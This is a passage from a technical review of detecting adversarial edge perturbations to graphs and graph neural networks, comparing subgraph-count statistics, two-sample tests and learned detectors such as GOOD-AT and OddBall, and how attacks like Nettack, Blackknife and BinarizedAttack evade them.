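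With a false-alarm rate below 15%, the method found 79.5% of the nodes that Nettack had attacked on Cora, 88.5% on Citeseer and 77.5% on Polblogs. A 15% rate on Cora would still mean about 400 false alarms. Against Metattack, the AUROC of the second statistic was 0.72 on Cora and 0.73 on Citeseer. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the test worked against Nettack because Nettack's degree constraint makes changes hard to notice across the whole graph but not around the target node.

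*Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* (Zhang, Regol and colleagues, 2021) develops a threshold test for single nodes and a kernel two-sample test for groups of nodes. The kernel test checks whether two sets of items come from the same distribution by comparing the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them. It can detect a change across a group that is too small to notice in any one node, but the defender has to choose the group first. Zhang and colleagues also applied their detection method to a network of Bitcoin transactions.

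### GOOD-AT and the cost of avoiding a detector

Li and colleagues give the best evidence that a learned edge detector can be hard for attackers to avoid. Their method, GOOD-AT, trains a GCN on the clean graph and then attacks that graph repeatedly with PGD. For each attacked copy, it trains a small neural network to distinguish the original edges from the attacker's, using both nodes' features and the vectors that the GCN computes for them. At test time, it removes an edge if any of these detectors flags it.

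Li and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks with full access to the detectors. The first discards every edge that a detector would flag and draws another, until it has used up the budget. The second adds the detectors' output to the attacker's objective as a penalty. The table shows accuracy on Cora.

| Attack rate | GCN, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, discarding flagged edges | GOOD-AT, penalty |
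|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| 9% | 72.2% | 82.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 78.6% |

In the fourth column, the detectors catch none of the attacker's edges, so GOOD-AT is no better than an ordinary GCN. At the highest attack rate, accuracy was still 76.5%, compared with 66.4% under ordinary PGD and about 85% without an attack. Avoiding the detectors therefore reduced the damage by more than half. By contrast, avoiding the whole-graph statistics in Jo and colleagues' experiments reduced the damage by at most two percentage points.

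Li and colleagues propose that this trade-off is general: the most damaging edges differ most from clean ones and are therefore the easiest to detect. They acknowledge that they haven't proved it. The figures also vary between experiments in the paper. In another experiment, GOOD-AT's accuracy under ordinary PGD at the 15% rate is 76.8%, nearly five points lower than in the table. Removing an edge whenever any one detector flags it could also remove many clean edges. If 20 detectors each flagged 1% of the clean edges independently, they would together remove 18% of them.

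### Should a detector count exactly?

A learned detector is itself a neural network, and attackers can fool neural networks. In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that can in theory count small subgraphs, and found that small changes to a graph made their counts badly wrong. If a network trained specifically to count triangles can miscount them, a defender has little reason to trust one that must also judge which edges are suspicious. An exact algorithm computes c(u,v) correctly on every graph by comparing two lists of neighbours, which takes little computation.

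I think this objection is right about counting but weaker as an argument about detection. Jo and colleagues' adaptive attacks evaded whole-graph statistics that were exact too. A miscount alone also doesn't defeat a detector like GOOD-AT. The attacker needs edges that the detector accepts and that still mislead the classifier, and those edges did much less damage in Li and colleagues' tests.

The objection does support giving a learned detector exact counts as inputs, because an ordinary GCN can't always compute these counts. For example, if all nodes have the same features, it computes the same vectors for two separate triangles as for a loop of six nodes, because every node in both graphs has two identical neighbours. EDoG's link predictor already takes the number of common neighbours as an input. An attacker has to alter the connections around an edge to change that input, which can use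 up more of the budget.

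## What a suspect graph can be compared with

A defender who still has the original graph can compare its edge list with the suspect graph's to find every edge the attacker added or deleted. An edge score can't find the deleted edges. The defender doesn't need subgraph counts for this comparison, and triangle counts would be less reliable because some edits don't change them.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov experiments of Jo and colleagues compared each attacked graph with its own original. A defender who had the original could list the changed edges instead of counting subgraphs. Defenders who need counts don't have the original, so they also have to allow for differences between clean graphs.

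There are two exceptions. The first is a graph whose nodes have lost their names, as in an anonymised copy, so the defender can't match the edge lists. Counts don't depend on names, so if they differ, the graphs differ (although equal counts don't prove that the graphs are the same). The second is a network that changes for legitimate reasons. Suppose Cora has gained 500 genuine citations since the last clean copy, and an attacker has added five more. The edge lists then differ by 505 edges, and the defender only has to score those. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the defender would flag 25 clean edges, compared with 289 if every edge in the graph were scored.

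### Random graphs as a reference

Without any clean data, a defender could compare the suspect graph with a mathematical model. The simplest is the Erdős-Rényi model, in which each pair of n nodes is joined independently with probability p. The number of triangles then has

- mean C(n,3) p³
- variance C(n,3)(p³ − p⁶) + 12 C(n,4)(p⁵ − p⁶).

The second part of the variance comes from pairs of triangles that share an edge and therefore tend to appear together. (*Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016), a set of lecture notes, has 6 in place of 12. This seems to be a slip, because each such pair enters the variance twice.)

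Under the model, a graph of Cora's size and density has about 10 triangles on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The real count of 1,630 is more than 500 standard deviations too high, so the test would flag clean Cora. It would also flag Cora after 264 random edge deletions, when about 1,400 triangles remain, so it can't distinguish the clean graph from the modified one.

Gao and Lafferty (2017) turned this comparison into a formal test in *Testing Network Structure Using Relations Between Small Subgraph Probabilities*. In the Erdős-Rényi model, the share of node triples that form a triangle should be close to p³, and the share that form an induced two-edge path should be close to 3p²(1−p). The test estimates p from the suspect graph, standardises the two discrepancies and adds their squares. As a sparse Erdős-Rényi graph grows and its average degree increases, the distribution of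 this sum approaches a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Gao and Lafferty designed the test to detect communities, and unmodified citation graphs already contain many of them, so a large sum does not by itself indicate an attack.

A better model would allow for unequal degrees. This is what Gao and Lafferty (2017), in *Testing for Global Network Structure Using Small Subgraph Statistics*, do in a second test. Their null model gives each node its own tendency to form edges but has no communities. If a large graph has m edges and P two-edge paths, the model expects about

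T₀ = (P/m)³ / 6

triangles. With T observed triangles, the statistic 2(√T − √T₀) is approximately standard normal when there are no communities.

For Cora, T₀ is about 142, much more than 10 but still far below 1,630. The statistic is 57 for the clean graph, 57 after 264 random additions and 53 after 264 random deletions. These changes barely affect the test result, and the deletions bring Cora slightly closer to fitting the model. Some real graphs do fit this model, however. Gao and Lafferty show two small networks of Facebook friends, one with clear communities that scored 8.25 and one without that scored 0.50. A graph like the second would at least pass the test before an attack.

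The defender could use a model that also reproduces the graph's triangle count or clustering, but would have to fit it to the suspect graph. If that graph was attacked, the model will reproduce the altered triangle count, so the test has to rely on something else, such as whether the number of four-cliques is plausible given the number of triangles. Each further constraint makes clean Cora more likely to pass the test, but also makes the model reproduce more of the attack's effects.

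### Clean snapshots and collections

Earlier snapshots or similar graphs give the defender a direct estimate of normal variation. Suppose a count has standard deviation σ among clean graphs, roughly follows a normal distribution, and shifts by s on average with each edit. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the defender puts the threshold 1.645σ from the clean mean, on the side where the attack is expected. To catch 80% of attacks, the average attack has to land another 0.842σ beyond the threshold. The budget at which detection becomes likely is therefore

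Δ ≥ 2.49 σ / |s|.

If the defender doesn't know the direction of the shift, 2.49 becomes 2.80.

Suppose the number of triangles in clean versions of Cora varies by 2%, so σ is about 33. A random deletion destroys 0.93 triangles on average, so about 90 deletions are enough for detection. A random addition creates only 0.012 on average, and the formula gives about 6,600 additions, more than the number of edges already in the graph. This is somewhat too high because the formula ignores triangles that contain two or three new edges. Counting these lowers the number to about 4,400, which is still an attack rate of 84%.

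An attack on a single node is too small to detect this way. If the number of two-edge paths also varies by 2%, adding five random edges shifts it by only 0.04 standard deviations, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the attack 5.4% of the time.

The standard deviation could be higher than 2%. *Two-Sample Tests for Large Random Graphs Using Network Statistics* (Ghoshdastidar, Gutzeit and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound for sparse graphs with independent edges, where any two nodes have at most one common neighbour in expectation. The variance of the triangle count is then at most four times its mean. For Cora's count, this allows a standard deviation of up to 81, or 5%, which would raise the number of deletions from 90 to about 230. Real networks could vary more than that, especially if they grow. Because of possible growth, a defender with snapshots should compare the suspect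 graph with the trend rather than with the average of past counts.

A defender can avoid assuming a normal distribution by ranking the suspect graph among N clean ones and flagging it if it is the most extreme. If the suspect graph is also clean, it will be flagged with probability 1/(N+1), so a 5% test needs at least 19 clean graphs.

### Testing several counts together

A change that looks ordinary in each of two subgraph counts may be very unusual in the combination. *Multivariate Inference of Network Moments by Subsampling* (2024) gives the example of two networks that may seem indistinguishable when one compares their counts of two-leaf stars and of three-leaf stars separately. These counts need a joint test because they are correlated, since every three-leaf star contains two-leaf stars.

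The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D. For two counts that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their clean means and have correlation ρ,

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

If the counts are normally distributed, a test at the 5% significance level flags the graph when D² exceeds 5.99. Suppose the numbers of two-edge paths and triangles both vary by 2% across clean versions of Cora, with a correlation of 0.9 because versions with more edges tend to have more of both. The table gives the approximate number of random edits needed for an 80% chance of detection.

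| Counts tested | Additions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 4,400 | 90 |
| Two-edge paths | 310 | 130 |
| Both together | 180 | 100 |

Random additions raise the number of paths and leave the number of triangles almost unchanged. The joint test uses the fact that this rarely happens in clean graphs if the two counts usually rise and fall together. Deletions lower both counts, much as ordinary variation can, so the joint test detects them slightly less well than a test of triangles alone. The example depends heavily on the assumed correlation, which a defender with few snapshots can't estimate well.

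*Statistical Inference for Network Samples Using Subgraph Counts* (Maugis, Priebe and colleagues, 2017) gives the theory for collections of small graphs. It assumes a graphon model, in which each node has a hidden random position and the probability of an edge depends on the positions of its two ends. It derives the covariance of any set of subgraph counts and proves that the average counts are jointly normal when the collection is large. In a simulation with 300 graphs of 40 to 49 nodes, testing two candidate models with counts of edges, triangles and four-cycles gave p-values of 0.6 for one and about 10⁻¹⁴ for the other.

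Averaging over many graphs helps if the attacker has altered them all, as GraphCloak does to a training set. If a count has standard deviation σ across graphs, its average over N graphs has standard deviation σ/√N. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 suspect graphs, a shift of 0.11σ per graph would be detectable with 80% power. GraphCloak's edge changes lowered the average number of edges by 0.9%, which would be detectable if the standard deviation across clean graphs were less than about 8% of the mean. Social networks in a collection like IMDB-BINARY probably vary far more.

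### When attacks are rare

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a defender who screens many graphs, few of which have been modified. Suppose one graph in 1,000 has been modified and the test detects 80% of attacks. Among 100,000 graphs, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only 1.6% of the alarms would be genuine. If one graph in 100 had been modified, 14% of the alarms would be genuine.

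For half the alarms to be genuine at the lower frequency, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.08%. This raises the threshold from 1.645σ to 3.16σ and the budget for 80% power from 2.49σ/|s| to 4.00σ/|s|. In the triangle example, reaching that power would take about 145 random deletions instead of 90. The increase is modest, but the calculation assumes that the tail of the clean distribution is normal, and checking a false-alarm rate of 0.08% directly would take thousands of clean graphs.

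### What two-sample tests guarantee

The power calculation treats σ as known. Ghoshdastidar and colleagues instead estimate it from the graphs themselves, so the defender needs only one reference graph and no matching of nodes. For two graphs of n nodes with T and T′ triangles, their test for sparse graphs reports a difference if

|T − T′| > 4 √(ln n) (√T + √T′).

Both kinds of error provably vanish as the graphs grow if the expected counts differ by at least the same expression with 7 in place of 4. No test can reliably detect differences much smaller than √T + √T′ across all the models considered, so this test is close to optimal, falling short only by the logarithm.

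Because the test makes so few assumptions, it detects only large changes in a graph like Cora. If the clean reference has 1,630 triangles, the test flags the suspect graph only when it has fewer than about 850 or more than about 2,660. Getting below 850 takes about 1,000 random deletions, or a fifth of all edges. Like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, this test assumes independent samples, so a defender whose two snapshots share most of their edges can use a much lower threshold.

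#### Signed triangles

In a dense random graph, most of the variation in the triangle count comes from variation in the number of edges. *Testing for high-dimensional geometry in random graphs* (2014) proposed a statistic that removes this noise, the signed triangle count. It sums

(A_ij − p)(A_ik − p)(A_jk − p)

over all sets of three nodes, where A_ij is 1 if i and j are joined and 0 otherwise. Triangles and triples with a single edge count positively. Induced two-edge paths and empty triples count negatively. In the Erdős-Rényi model, the sum has mean 0 and variance C(n,3) p³(1−p)³.

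With 1,000 nodes and p = 1/2, the standard deviation is about 88,000 for the ordinary triangle count and about 1,600 for the signed count. Signed triangle counts were first used to test whether edges join nodes that lie close together on a high-dimensional sphere, which produces extra triangles. This effect weakens as the number of dimensions rises. For n nodes and a fixed p, ordinary triangles detect it up to roughly n² dimensions and signed triangles up to roughly n³, beyond which no test works. *Testing thresholds for high-dimensional sparse random geometric graphs* (2021) extends the analysis of signed triangles to sparse graphs.

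For scattered edits, though, the signed triangle count removes the signal along with the noise. Adding 264 random edges to the dense graph above creates about 66,000 ordinary triangles, a shift of 0.75 standard deviations. The number of edges also rises by 0.75 standard deviations, so the triangles add no information beyond the edge count. The expected change in the signed count is practically zero. In an Erdős-Rényi graph as sparse as Cora, shared edges account for less than 2% of the variance of the triangle count, so using signed triangles would barely reduce the variance.

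*A principled (and practical) test for network comparison* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Gunderson and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar correction to other patterns. It converts subgraph densities into graph cumulants by subtracting the part of each density that smaller patterns account for. The resulting test had more power than one based on the raw densities in theoretical analysis, in simulations and on real data.

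#### How many graphs a defender needs

Dan (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing for Random Graphs without Vertex Correspondence*, works out what it costs to compare graphs whose nodes can't be matched. The clean graphs follow the Erdős-Rényi model. In the altered ones, a hidden random split divides the nodes into two groups, and the edge probability is p + δ within a group and p − δ between them. Every node keeps its expected degree. The strength of the signal in one graph is

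t = nδ² / (p(1−p)).

When t is below 1, a test needs on the order of 1/t³ graphs of each kind, and counting signed triangles achieves this rate. If the nodes are matched and the split is the same in every altered graph, a test needs only on the order of 1/t graphs of each kind.

With 1,000 nodes, p = 1/2 and t = 1/2, the edge probabilities are 51.1% and 48.9%, which amounts to moving about 2,800 of the 250,000 edges. By Dan's formula for large graphs, signed triangles need about 600 clean and 600 altered graphs for 80% power at the 5% level. With matched nodes, a few dozen would be enough. A defender with snapshots of one network should therefore keep the node names rather than reduce each snapshot to a list of counts.

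Dan's result also implies that the test needs to count cycles. In this setting, the expected number of copies of any tree, including two-edge paths and stars, is exactly the same in clean and altered graphs, and a test that uses a fixed set of tree counts has no power in the limit of large graphs. This holds only when the clean model gives every node the same expected degree. In models with unequal expected degrees, most changes also affect the expected counts of some small patterns more directly, and the number of graphs needed falls to order 1/t even without matched nodes. Citation graphs are closer to these models, so the 1/t³ rate is probably too pessimistic for them.

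### Planted cliques and scattered edges

Much of detection theory concerns a planted subgraph, a particular pattern inserted into a random graph. A clique is the easiest such pattern to detect by counting small subgraphs. On Cora with 2% variation, adding 36 edges to form a nine-node clique creates at least 84 new triangles, which would be enough to pass 80% power. Reaching that power with scattered edges would take about 4,400 of them.

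The contrast is even sharper without Cora's natural clustering. An Erdős-Rényi graph of the same size contains a four-clique only about once in 50,000 draws, so a planted clique of four nodes, which takes six edges, would be near-proof of tampering. Now suppose the attacker divides the nodes into two random halves and moves edges so that more of them lie within a half. Gao and Lafferty show that no test can reliably detect such a split in large graphs if

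n(a−b)² / (2(a+b)) < 1,

where a and b are the edge probabilities within and between the halves. Taking this limit at face value for Cora's size and density, the attacker could move about 1,300 of the 5,278 edges and stay below it. The individual edges aren't unusual, and the defender doesn't know which halves to compare.

An attack on a classifier looks more like the second case than the first, because DICE and Metattack choose edges for their effect on predictions, which doesn't require building a clique. A direct attack on one node falls between the two cases, since it adds a star around the target.

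In *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models*, Elimelech and Huleihel (2026) study detection when an adversary can also delete edges outside the planted pattern. The background is an Erdős-Rényi graph with a fixed edge probability, and the adversary may delete edges even when nothing has been planted. The effect on detection depends on the pattern's maximum density, the largest ratio of edges to nodes in any part of it. A clique on k nodes has density (k−1)/2, while a star or any other tree has density below 1.

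Reliable detection of a planted pattern is impossible when the pattern's density is well below the logarithm of its size and the pattern covers only a small part of the graph. A large random graph is likely to contain a copy of such a pattern by chance. The adversary can delete everything except one copy, whether it was planted or arose by chance, so the defender sees the same kind of graph in both cases.

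Without the adversary, a defender could find a large star by checking the highest degree in the graph. In Elimelech and Huleihel's simulations with up to 2,000 nodes, the adversary deleted each edge outside the star with probability 1/3, and the degree test then did about as well as random guessing.

Dense patterns can still be detected after deletions elsewhere in the graph. For a clique, the deletions don't change the smallest size that can be detected in principle, which is about 2 log₂ n nodes when p = 1/2, or 20 nodes in a graph of 1,000. The test that detects cliques this small has to search every possible position, which is far too slow for large graphs. Elimelech and Huleihel also give an efficient test that withstands the deletions, but it needs a clique with on the order of √n nodes.

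The adversary here can delete as much of the background as it likes, so it is much stronger than an attacker who can change only a few edges. The impossibility result therefore doesn't prove that a small star-shaped attack on Cora is undetectable. It does show that a raised degree or edge count is unreliable evidence, because deletions elsewhere can cancel the increase. Deletions outside a clique, by contrast, leave all the clique's triangles in place.

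### Gradual rewiring

Researchers who evaluate graph generators face a similar problem. They need to measure how far a collection of generated graphs is from a collection of real ones, with no matching between the nodes. They often compute the orbit counts of every node and compare the distributions of these counts with a kernel distance.

*Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* (2021), by O'Bray and colleagues, tests such distances by randomly inserting, deleting or swapping edges, or adding nodes, and recording how each distance changes as more changes are made to the graphs. This is close to the experiment a defender would want, with the probability of changing an edge serving as the attack rate.

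The scoring method limits what we can conclude about detection from these results. As *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* (2022) points out, O'Bray and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between the distance and the amount of damage, which penalises a distance that rises steadily but not linearly. Counts of small subgraphs also change nonlinearly. Moving a share r of a sparse graph's edges to random places leaves about (1−r)³ of the triangles, as random deletion does, so the first edits destroy the most triangles. A distance proportional to the share of lost triangles would have a correlation of only 0.92 with r for r from 0 to 1, although it responds most strongly to the small changes that matter for attacks.

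A high correlation also doesn't give a detection limit. Finding one requires measuring the spread of the distance between two clean collections, then finding the smallest r at which damaged graphs fall outside that spread. The best pattern to count also depends on the graph. For example, a square grid has no triangles, but rewiring 5% of its edges would destroy about 19% of its four-cycles.

Dan's experiments come closer to measuring a limit. In one simulation with degree-preserving changes, a test using signed triangle counts needed about 65 graphs per group to detect the difference half the time. Distances based on degrees or on randomly initialised graph neural networks detected it no more often than their false-alarm rate. On protein graphs, signed cycle counts with a correction for degree detected the difference half the time with at most six graphs per group. Orbit counts include cycles,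 so they can register changes that degree-based distances miss.

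## Which counts an attacker can leave unchanged, and at what cost

A clean reference helps a defender detect an attack only if the attack changes the counts being compared, and some edits change none of them. Suppose four papers form a row, b–a–c–d, and an attacker replaces the edges a–b and c–d with a–d and b–c. The papers now form the row d–a–c–b, which has the same shape and therefore the same subgraph counts. But b is now linked to c instead of a, so if a and c come from different fields, a GCN mixes different features into b's vector.

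Exchanging the endpoints of two edges like this preserves every degree in a graph of any size, because each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one. It therefore also preserves the number of two-edge paths and the number of stars of each larger size. The statistic Λ in Nettack's degree test stays at exactly zero, however many exchanges the attacker makes.

Triangles and cycles can change if the four nodes have other neighbours. Suppose a, b and x form one triangle, c, d and y form another, and there are no other edges. The same exchange turns the two triangles into a single loop of six nodes. In general, the triangle count changes by

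c(a,d) + c(b,c) − c(a,b) − c(c,d),

where the first two terms are the common neighbours after the deletions and the last two are those before them. Here the change is 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

On Cora, 264 edits allow 66 exchanges. If the attacker picks the edges at random, the 132 deletions destroy about 120 of the 1,630 triangles and the additions create far fewer, so the triangle count falls by about 7%. A defender would probably detect this if the count varied by 2% across clean versions of Cora.

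### Keeping the triangles as well

The triangle count stays the same if none of the deleted or added edges is part of a triangle. Every node then keeps its degree and its number of triangles, so its clustering coefficient can't change either. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests for degrees and clustering coefficients would both give D = 0, and OddBall, which uses only a node's degree and triangles, would give every node the same score as before.

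A sparse graph allows many such exchanges. If 40% of Cora's edges are in no triangle, they form about 2.2 million pairs, and each pair can exchange endpoints in two ways. Most of the new edges would close no triangle, because random pairs of papers rarely have a common neighbour. Far fewer exchanges would qualify in a dense graph like Squirrel, where random pairs often have common neighbours.

Exchanges use up the attack budget faster than simple additions. Suppose a target's four neighbours are all in its own class, and the attacker wants most of its neighbours to be from another class.

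| Edits | What stays fixed | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding edges to the target | nothing | 5 |
| Replacing the target's neighbours | the target's degree | 6 |
| Exchanging endpoints | every degree | 12 |

Keeping the target's degree unchanged takes only one extra edit, since replacing a neighbour also removes a link to the right class. Keeping every other node's degree unchanged as well doubles the number of edits. An attacker limited to five edits could then make only one exchange, which would replace only one of the four neighbours.

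### An attack that keeps the target's degree

Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Blackknife*, tested an attack that replaces a target node's neighbours. They ran it against five kinds of graph neural network on three graphs, each with several types of node, such as films, actors and directors. Each rewiring deletes one of the target's edges and adds another of the same type, so the target keeps its degree for every type of edge. The attacker knows the targets' classes but sees only the edges around them, and never queries the model.

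After one rewiring, the models misclassified 24% to 58% of the targets they had previously classified correctly, and after three, 54% to 84%. So an attack can succeed without changing the target's degree. But if the target loses neighbour x and gains neighbour y, the degrees of x and y do change. The number of two-edge paths then changes by d(y) − d(x) + 1, which is zero only if x had exactly one more neighbour than y.

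It is harder to say how much the constraint weakened the attack, because Gao and colleagues did not run Blackknife without it. In 41 of 45 comparisons with three earlier attacks that could change the target's degree, Blackknife did better with the same number of edits. The attacks differ in other ways too, but this result makes it unlikely that the constraint weakened Blackknife much.

A separately trained classifier for detecting altered neighbourhoods cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 65% on one graph, from 69% to 51% on another and from 63% to 45% on the third. Some evidence of the attack therefore remained, even though Gao and colleagues had fixed the target's degree and Blackknife included a penalty for looking altered. Triangles may not have been part of this evidence. The film graph appears to join films only to actors and directors, so it would have no triangles before or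 after an attack. Its shortest possible cycle has four edges, as when two films share two actors.

### What all counts together determine

A defender who could count every pattern would detect any change to the graph's shape. This follows from László Lovász's 1967 theorem, which concerns homomorphisms rather than copies. A homomorphism assigns each node of a pattern to a node of the graph so that every edge of the pattern lands on an edge of the graph. Two pattern nodes may land on the same graph node if no edge joins them. In the earlier five-node graph, the two-edge path has 44 homomorphisms, two for each of its 15 copies and 14 more in which both ends land on the same node.

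*On the Expressive Power of Homomorphism Counts* (2021) states Lovász's result that two graphs have the same number of homomorphisms from every pattern exactly when they are identical except for the names of their nodes. The same result for counts of copies has a short proof, because the graph G is itself one of the patterns. If G′ has the same counts as G, then G′ contains a copy of G. G′ also has the same number of nodes and edges as G, so it has no nodes or edges outside that copy.

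But some of the patterns needed for this guarantee are as large as the graph. In practice, a defender can count only small patterns, and many different graphs have the same counts of these. For example, there are nine connected patterns with two to four nodes. In a graph of 20 nodes, their counts can take at most about 10³⁵ combinations of values, while there are at least 6 × 10³⁸ different graphs of that size, so on average more than 6,000 graphs share each combination.

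In one example, five genetics papers form a loop and five robotics papers form another. In a single exchange, the attacker deletes one edge from each loop and reconnects the four endpoints with two edges between the fields, which makes one loop of ten papers.

| Pattern | Two loops of five | One loop of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 10 | 10 |
| Two-edge path | 10 | 10 |
| Three-edge path | 10 | 10 |
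| Triangle | 0 | 0 |
| Four-cycle | 0 | 0 |
| Five-cycle | 2 | 0 |
| Edge between the two fields | 0 | 2 |

A defender who counts only patterns of up to four nodes can't distinguish two separate five-cycles from one ten-cycle. Counting five-cycles reveals this attack, but it wouldn't reveal the same attack on two six-cycles. For any limit on pattern size, two cycles one node longer than the limit can be merged without changing the counts. This always takes four edits, because the attacker removes one edge from each cycle and adds two edges to join them.

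These graphs contain no triangles, but graphs with many triangles can also have the same counts of small subgraphs. One such pair is the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, which both have the 16 squares of a four-by-four board as vertices. In the rook's graph, two squares are joined if they share a row or column. In the Shrikhande graph, the board wraps around so that opposite sides meet, and each square is joined to the squares above, below, left and right of it and to its two neighbours along one diagonal direction, which is the same for every square.

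| Pattern | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 48 | 48 |
| Two-edge path | 240 | 240 |
| Triangle | 32 | 32 |
| Four-cycle | 60 | 60 |
| Clique of four | 8 | 0 |

The four-node clique is the only connected pattern with up to four nodes whose count differs between the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. This pair is less worrying as an attack, because the rook's graph has eight of these cliques, no two of which share an edge, and the Shrikhande graph has none. Turning the first graph into the second therefore takes at least eight deletions and eight additions, and these 16 changes equal a third of the number of edges.

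### Which counts the attacked model depends on

The classifier can't tell some graphs apart, and this limits which attacks can work. Colour refinement starts by giving every node the same colour. In each round, two nodes of the same colour continue to share a colour only if they have the same number of neighbours of each colour. Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018) proved in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* that colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both.

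A message-passing network has the same limitation. If two nodes have the same colour in every round, they receive the same messages in every layer and end up with the same vector. To include node features, one can give each feature vector its own starting colour and count trees whose nodes carry features.

The theorem would be false for counts of copies instead of homomorphisms. Colour refinement can't distinguish two disjoint triangles from a six-vertex cycle, and both graphs have 48 homomorphisms from the three-edge path. But the triangles contain no copies of that path, while the cycle contains six.

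A simplified network that sums neighbours' features twice, without weights, computes tree counts. Its output for the word "genome" at a paper v is the number of two-step walks from v to papers that contain the word. This equals the number of homomorphisms from a two-edge path that map one end to v and the other to a paper containing "genome".

So if an attack changes a trained network's output for a target, it must change the number of homomorphisms from at least one feature-carrying tree fixed at that target. It need not change triangles, or any count that ignores features. (In a poisoning attack, the target's prediction can also change because the network has learned different weights, even if nothing near the target has changed.)

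The two loops of papers illustrate this if each genetics paper has the feature 1 and each robotics paper has the feature 0. Every paper has two neighbours, so each round of a GCN's averaging gives the paper and each neighbour a weight of 1/3. After two rounds, a genetics paper has the value 1 in the original graph, while a genetics paper at one of the new edges has the value 2/3 in the modified graph. The exchange raises the number of two-step walks from that paper to robotics papers from zero to one, but it does not change the count of any pattern with up to four nodes if one ignores features.

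The exchange creates two edges between fields, a change that may be far too small to detect. The loops had no such edges before, but Cora already has more than 1,000 edges between classes, so two more would be an increase of less than 0.2%.

The defender also doesn't know which tree to count. Cora's features record 1,433 words, so a single edge with one word at each end has about a million possible patterns. To test them all and keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the defender would have to ignore any count that shifted by less than about 5.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 when testing a single pattern. Two-edge paths with a word at each node would add more than a billion patterns.

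The guarantee would be weaker for a more powerful classifier. Dell and colleagues extend their theorem to versions of colour refinement that colour groups of nodes, which correspond to a wider range of patterns, including cycles. If a network's output can depend on the counts of all these patterns, a change in the output could come from any of them, so the defender knows less about which counts must have changed.

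The theorem still helps a defender decide what to measure, because it shows that the only counts the attacker had to change may be ones that involve node features. The Jaccard defence, for example, looks for edges between nodes that have no words in common. This takes one check per edge instead of a million separate counts.

### The cost of evading OddBall

OddBall is a good test of how hard it is to evade a detector based on subgraph counts, because it uses no features. If a node has N neighbours, its egonet has E edges and the fitted curve predicts Ê edges, its anomaly score is

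max(E, Ê)/min(E, Ê) × ln(|E − Ê| + 1).

In the earlier illustration, the paper's score rises from about 0.8 to about 2.7 when the attacker links it to five unrelated papers.

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *BinarizedAttack*, studied an attacker who knows the graph and the detector and wants to lower the scores of chosen nodes. In two synthetic graphs and samples of three real networks, each with about 1,000 nodes, they targeted 10 or 30 of the 50 most anomalous nodes. The attack cut the targets' combined score by up to 90%, changing less than 2% of the edges for 10 targets and less than 5% for 30. On the real networks, the attack needed about four to nine edits per target. One node's score fell from 8.4 to 0.29.

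Fitting OddBall's curve with outlier-resistant methods reduced the attack's effect only slightly. The altered graphs also misled two detectors the attack had not been designed for. One of them, ReFeX, starts from the same two egonet features. After 100 edits to a network of votes among Wikipedia users, the predicted probability that the targets were anomalous fell by 56%. *From Bi-Level to One-Level* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2022) later extended the attack to detectors built on GCNs.

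These results are strong evidence that a count-based score for single nodes gives little protection against an attacker who knows it. But the attack left other evidence. Zhu and colleagues used a permutation test to compare the averages of N and E before and after the attack on 30 targets. The test repeatedly shuffles the values between the two graphs to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The table gives the range of p-values over five experiments on each network.

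| Network | Degree, N | Edges in the egonet, E |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.66–0.75 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Blogcatalog | 0.65–0.72 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Wikivote | 0.56–0.58 | 0.005–0.02 |

They used a significance level of 1% and concluded that the attack was mostly unnoticeable. At the usual 5%, the test on E would reject in all ten experiments on Bitcoin-Alpha and Wikivote. The average of E is (2m + 3T)/n for a graph with n nodes, m edges and T triangles. The average degree hardly changed, so hiding 30 nodes from a local test must have shifted this average mostly by changing the total number of triangles in the graph.

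A defender without the original graph might not detect this shift, because ordinary variation between clean graphs could hide it. The attacker also had no reason to keep the number of triangles fixed, and might have managed to with a few more edits.

### Why the attacker's knowledge matters

Detectors and defences usually look better before someone designs an attack against them. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against such adaptive attacks. It then designed adaptive attacks for seven popular defences, chosen to include ones that change the graph, the model or its training. All seven were less robust than reported, and some were less robust than an undefended GCN.

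The survey shows that a high AUROC against Metattack or PGD is weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who has read its description, but it doesn't show that evasion is always easy. The seven defences are a small share of the 49, and they try to keep predictions correct rather than test subgraph counts. GOOD-AT, a later defence, kept much of its benefit even when the attacker avoided its detectors.

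### Attacks that choose nodes by their orbits

An attacker can use orbit counts to choose where to add edges. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) computes all 73 orbit counts for every node and labels each node by its two most frequent orbits. It then links the target only to nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18. Both orbits are positions at the end of a chain, three or four edges from another end of the subgraph, so these nodes tend to lie on the periphery of the network.

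They chose this group because existing attacks seemed to favour it. The table gives the group's share of all nodes and of the nodes that Nettack picked for its first edit. BlogCatalog is a social network of bloggers.

| Graph | Share of all nodes | Share of Nettack's first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% |
| Polblogs | 9.4% | 97.5% |
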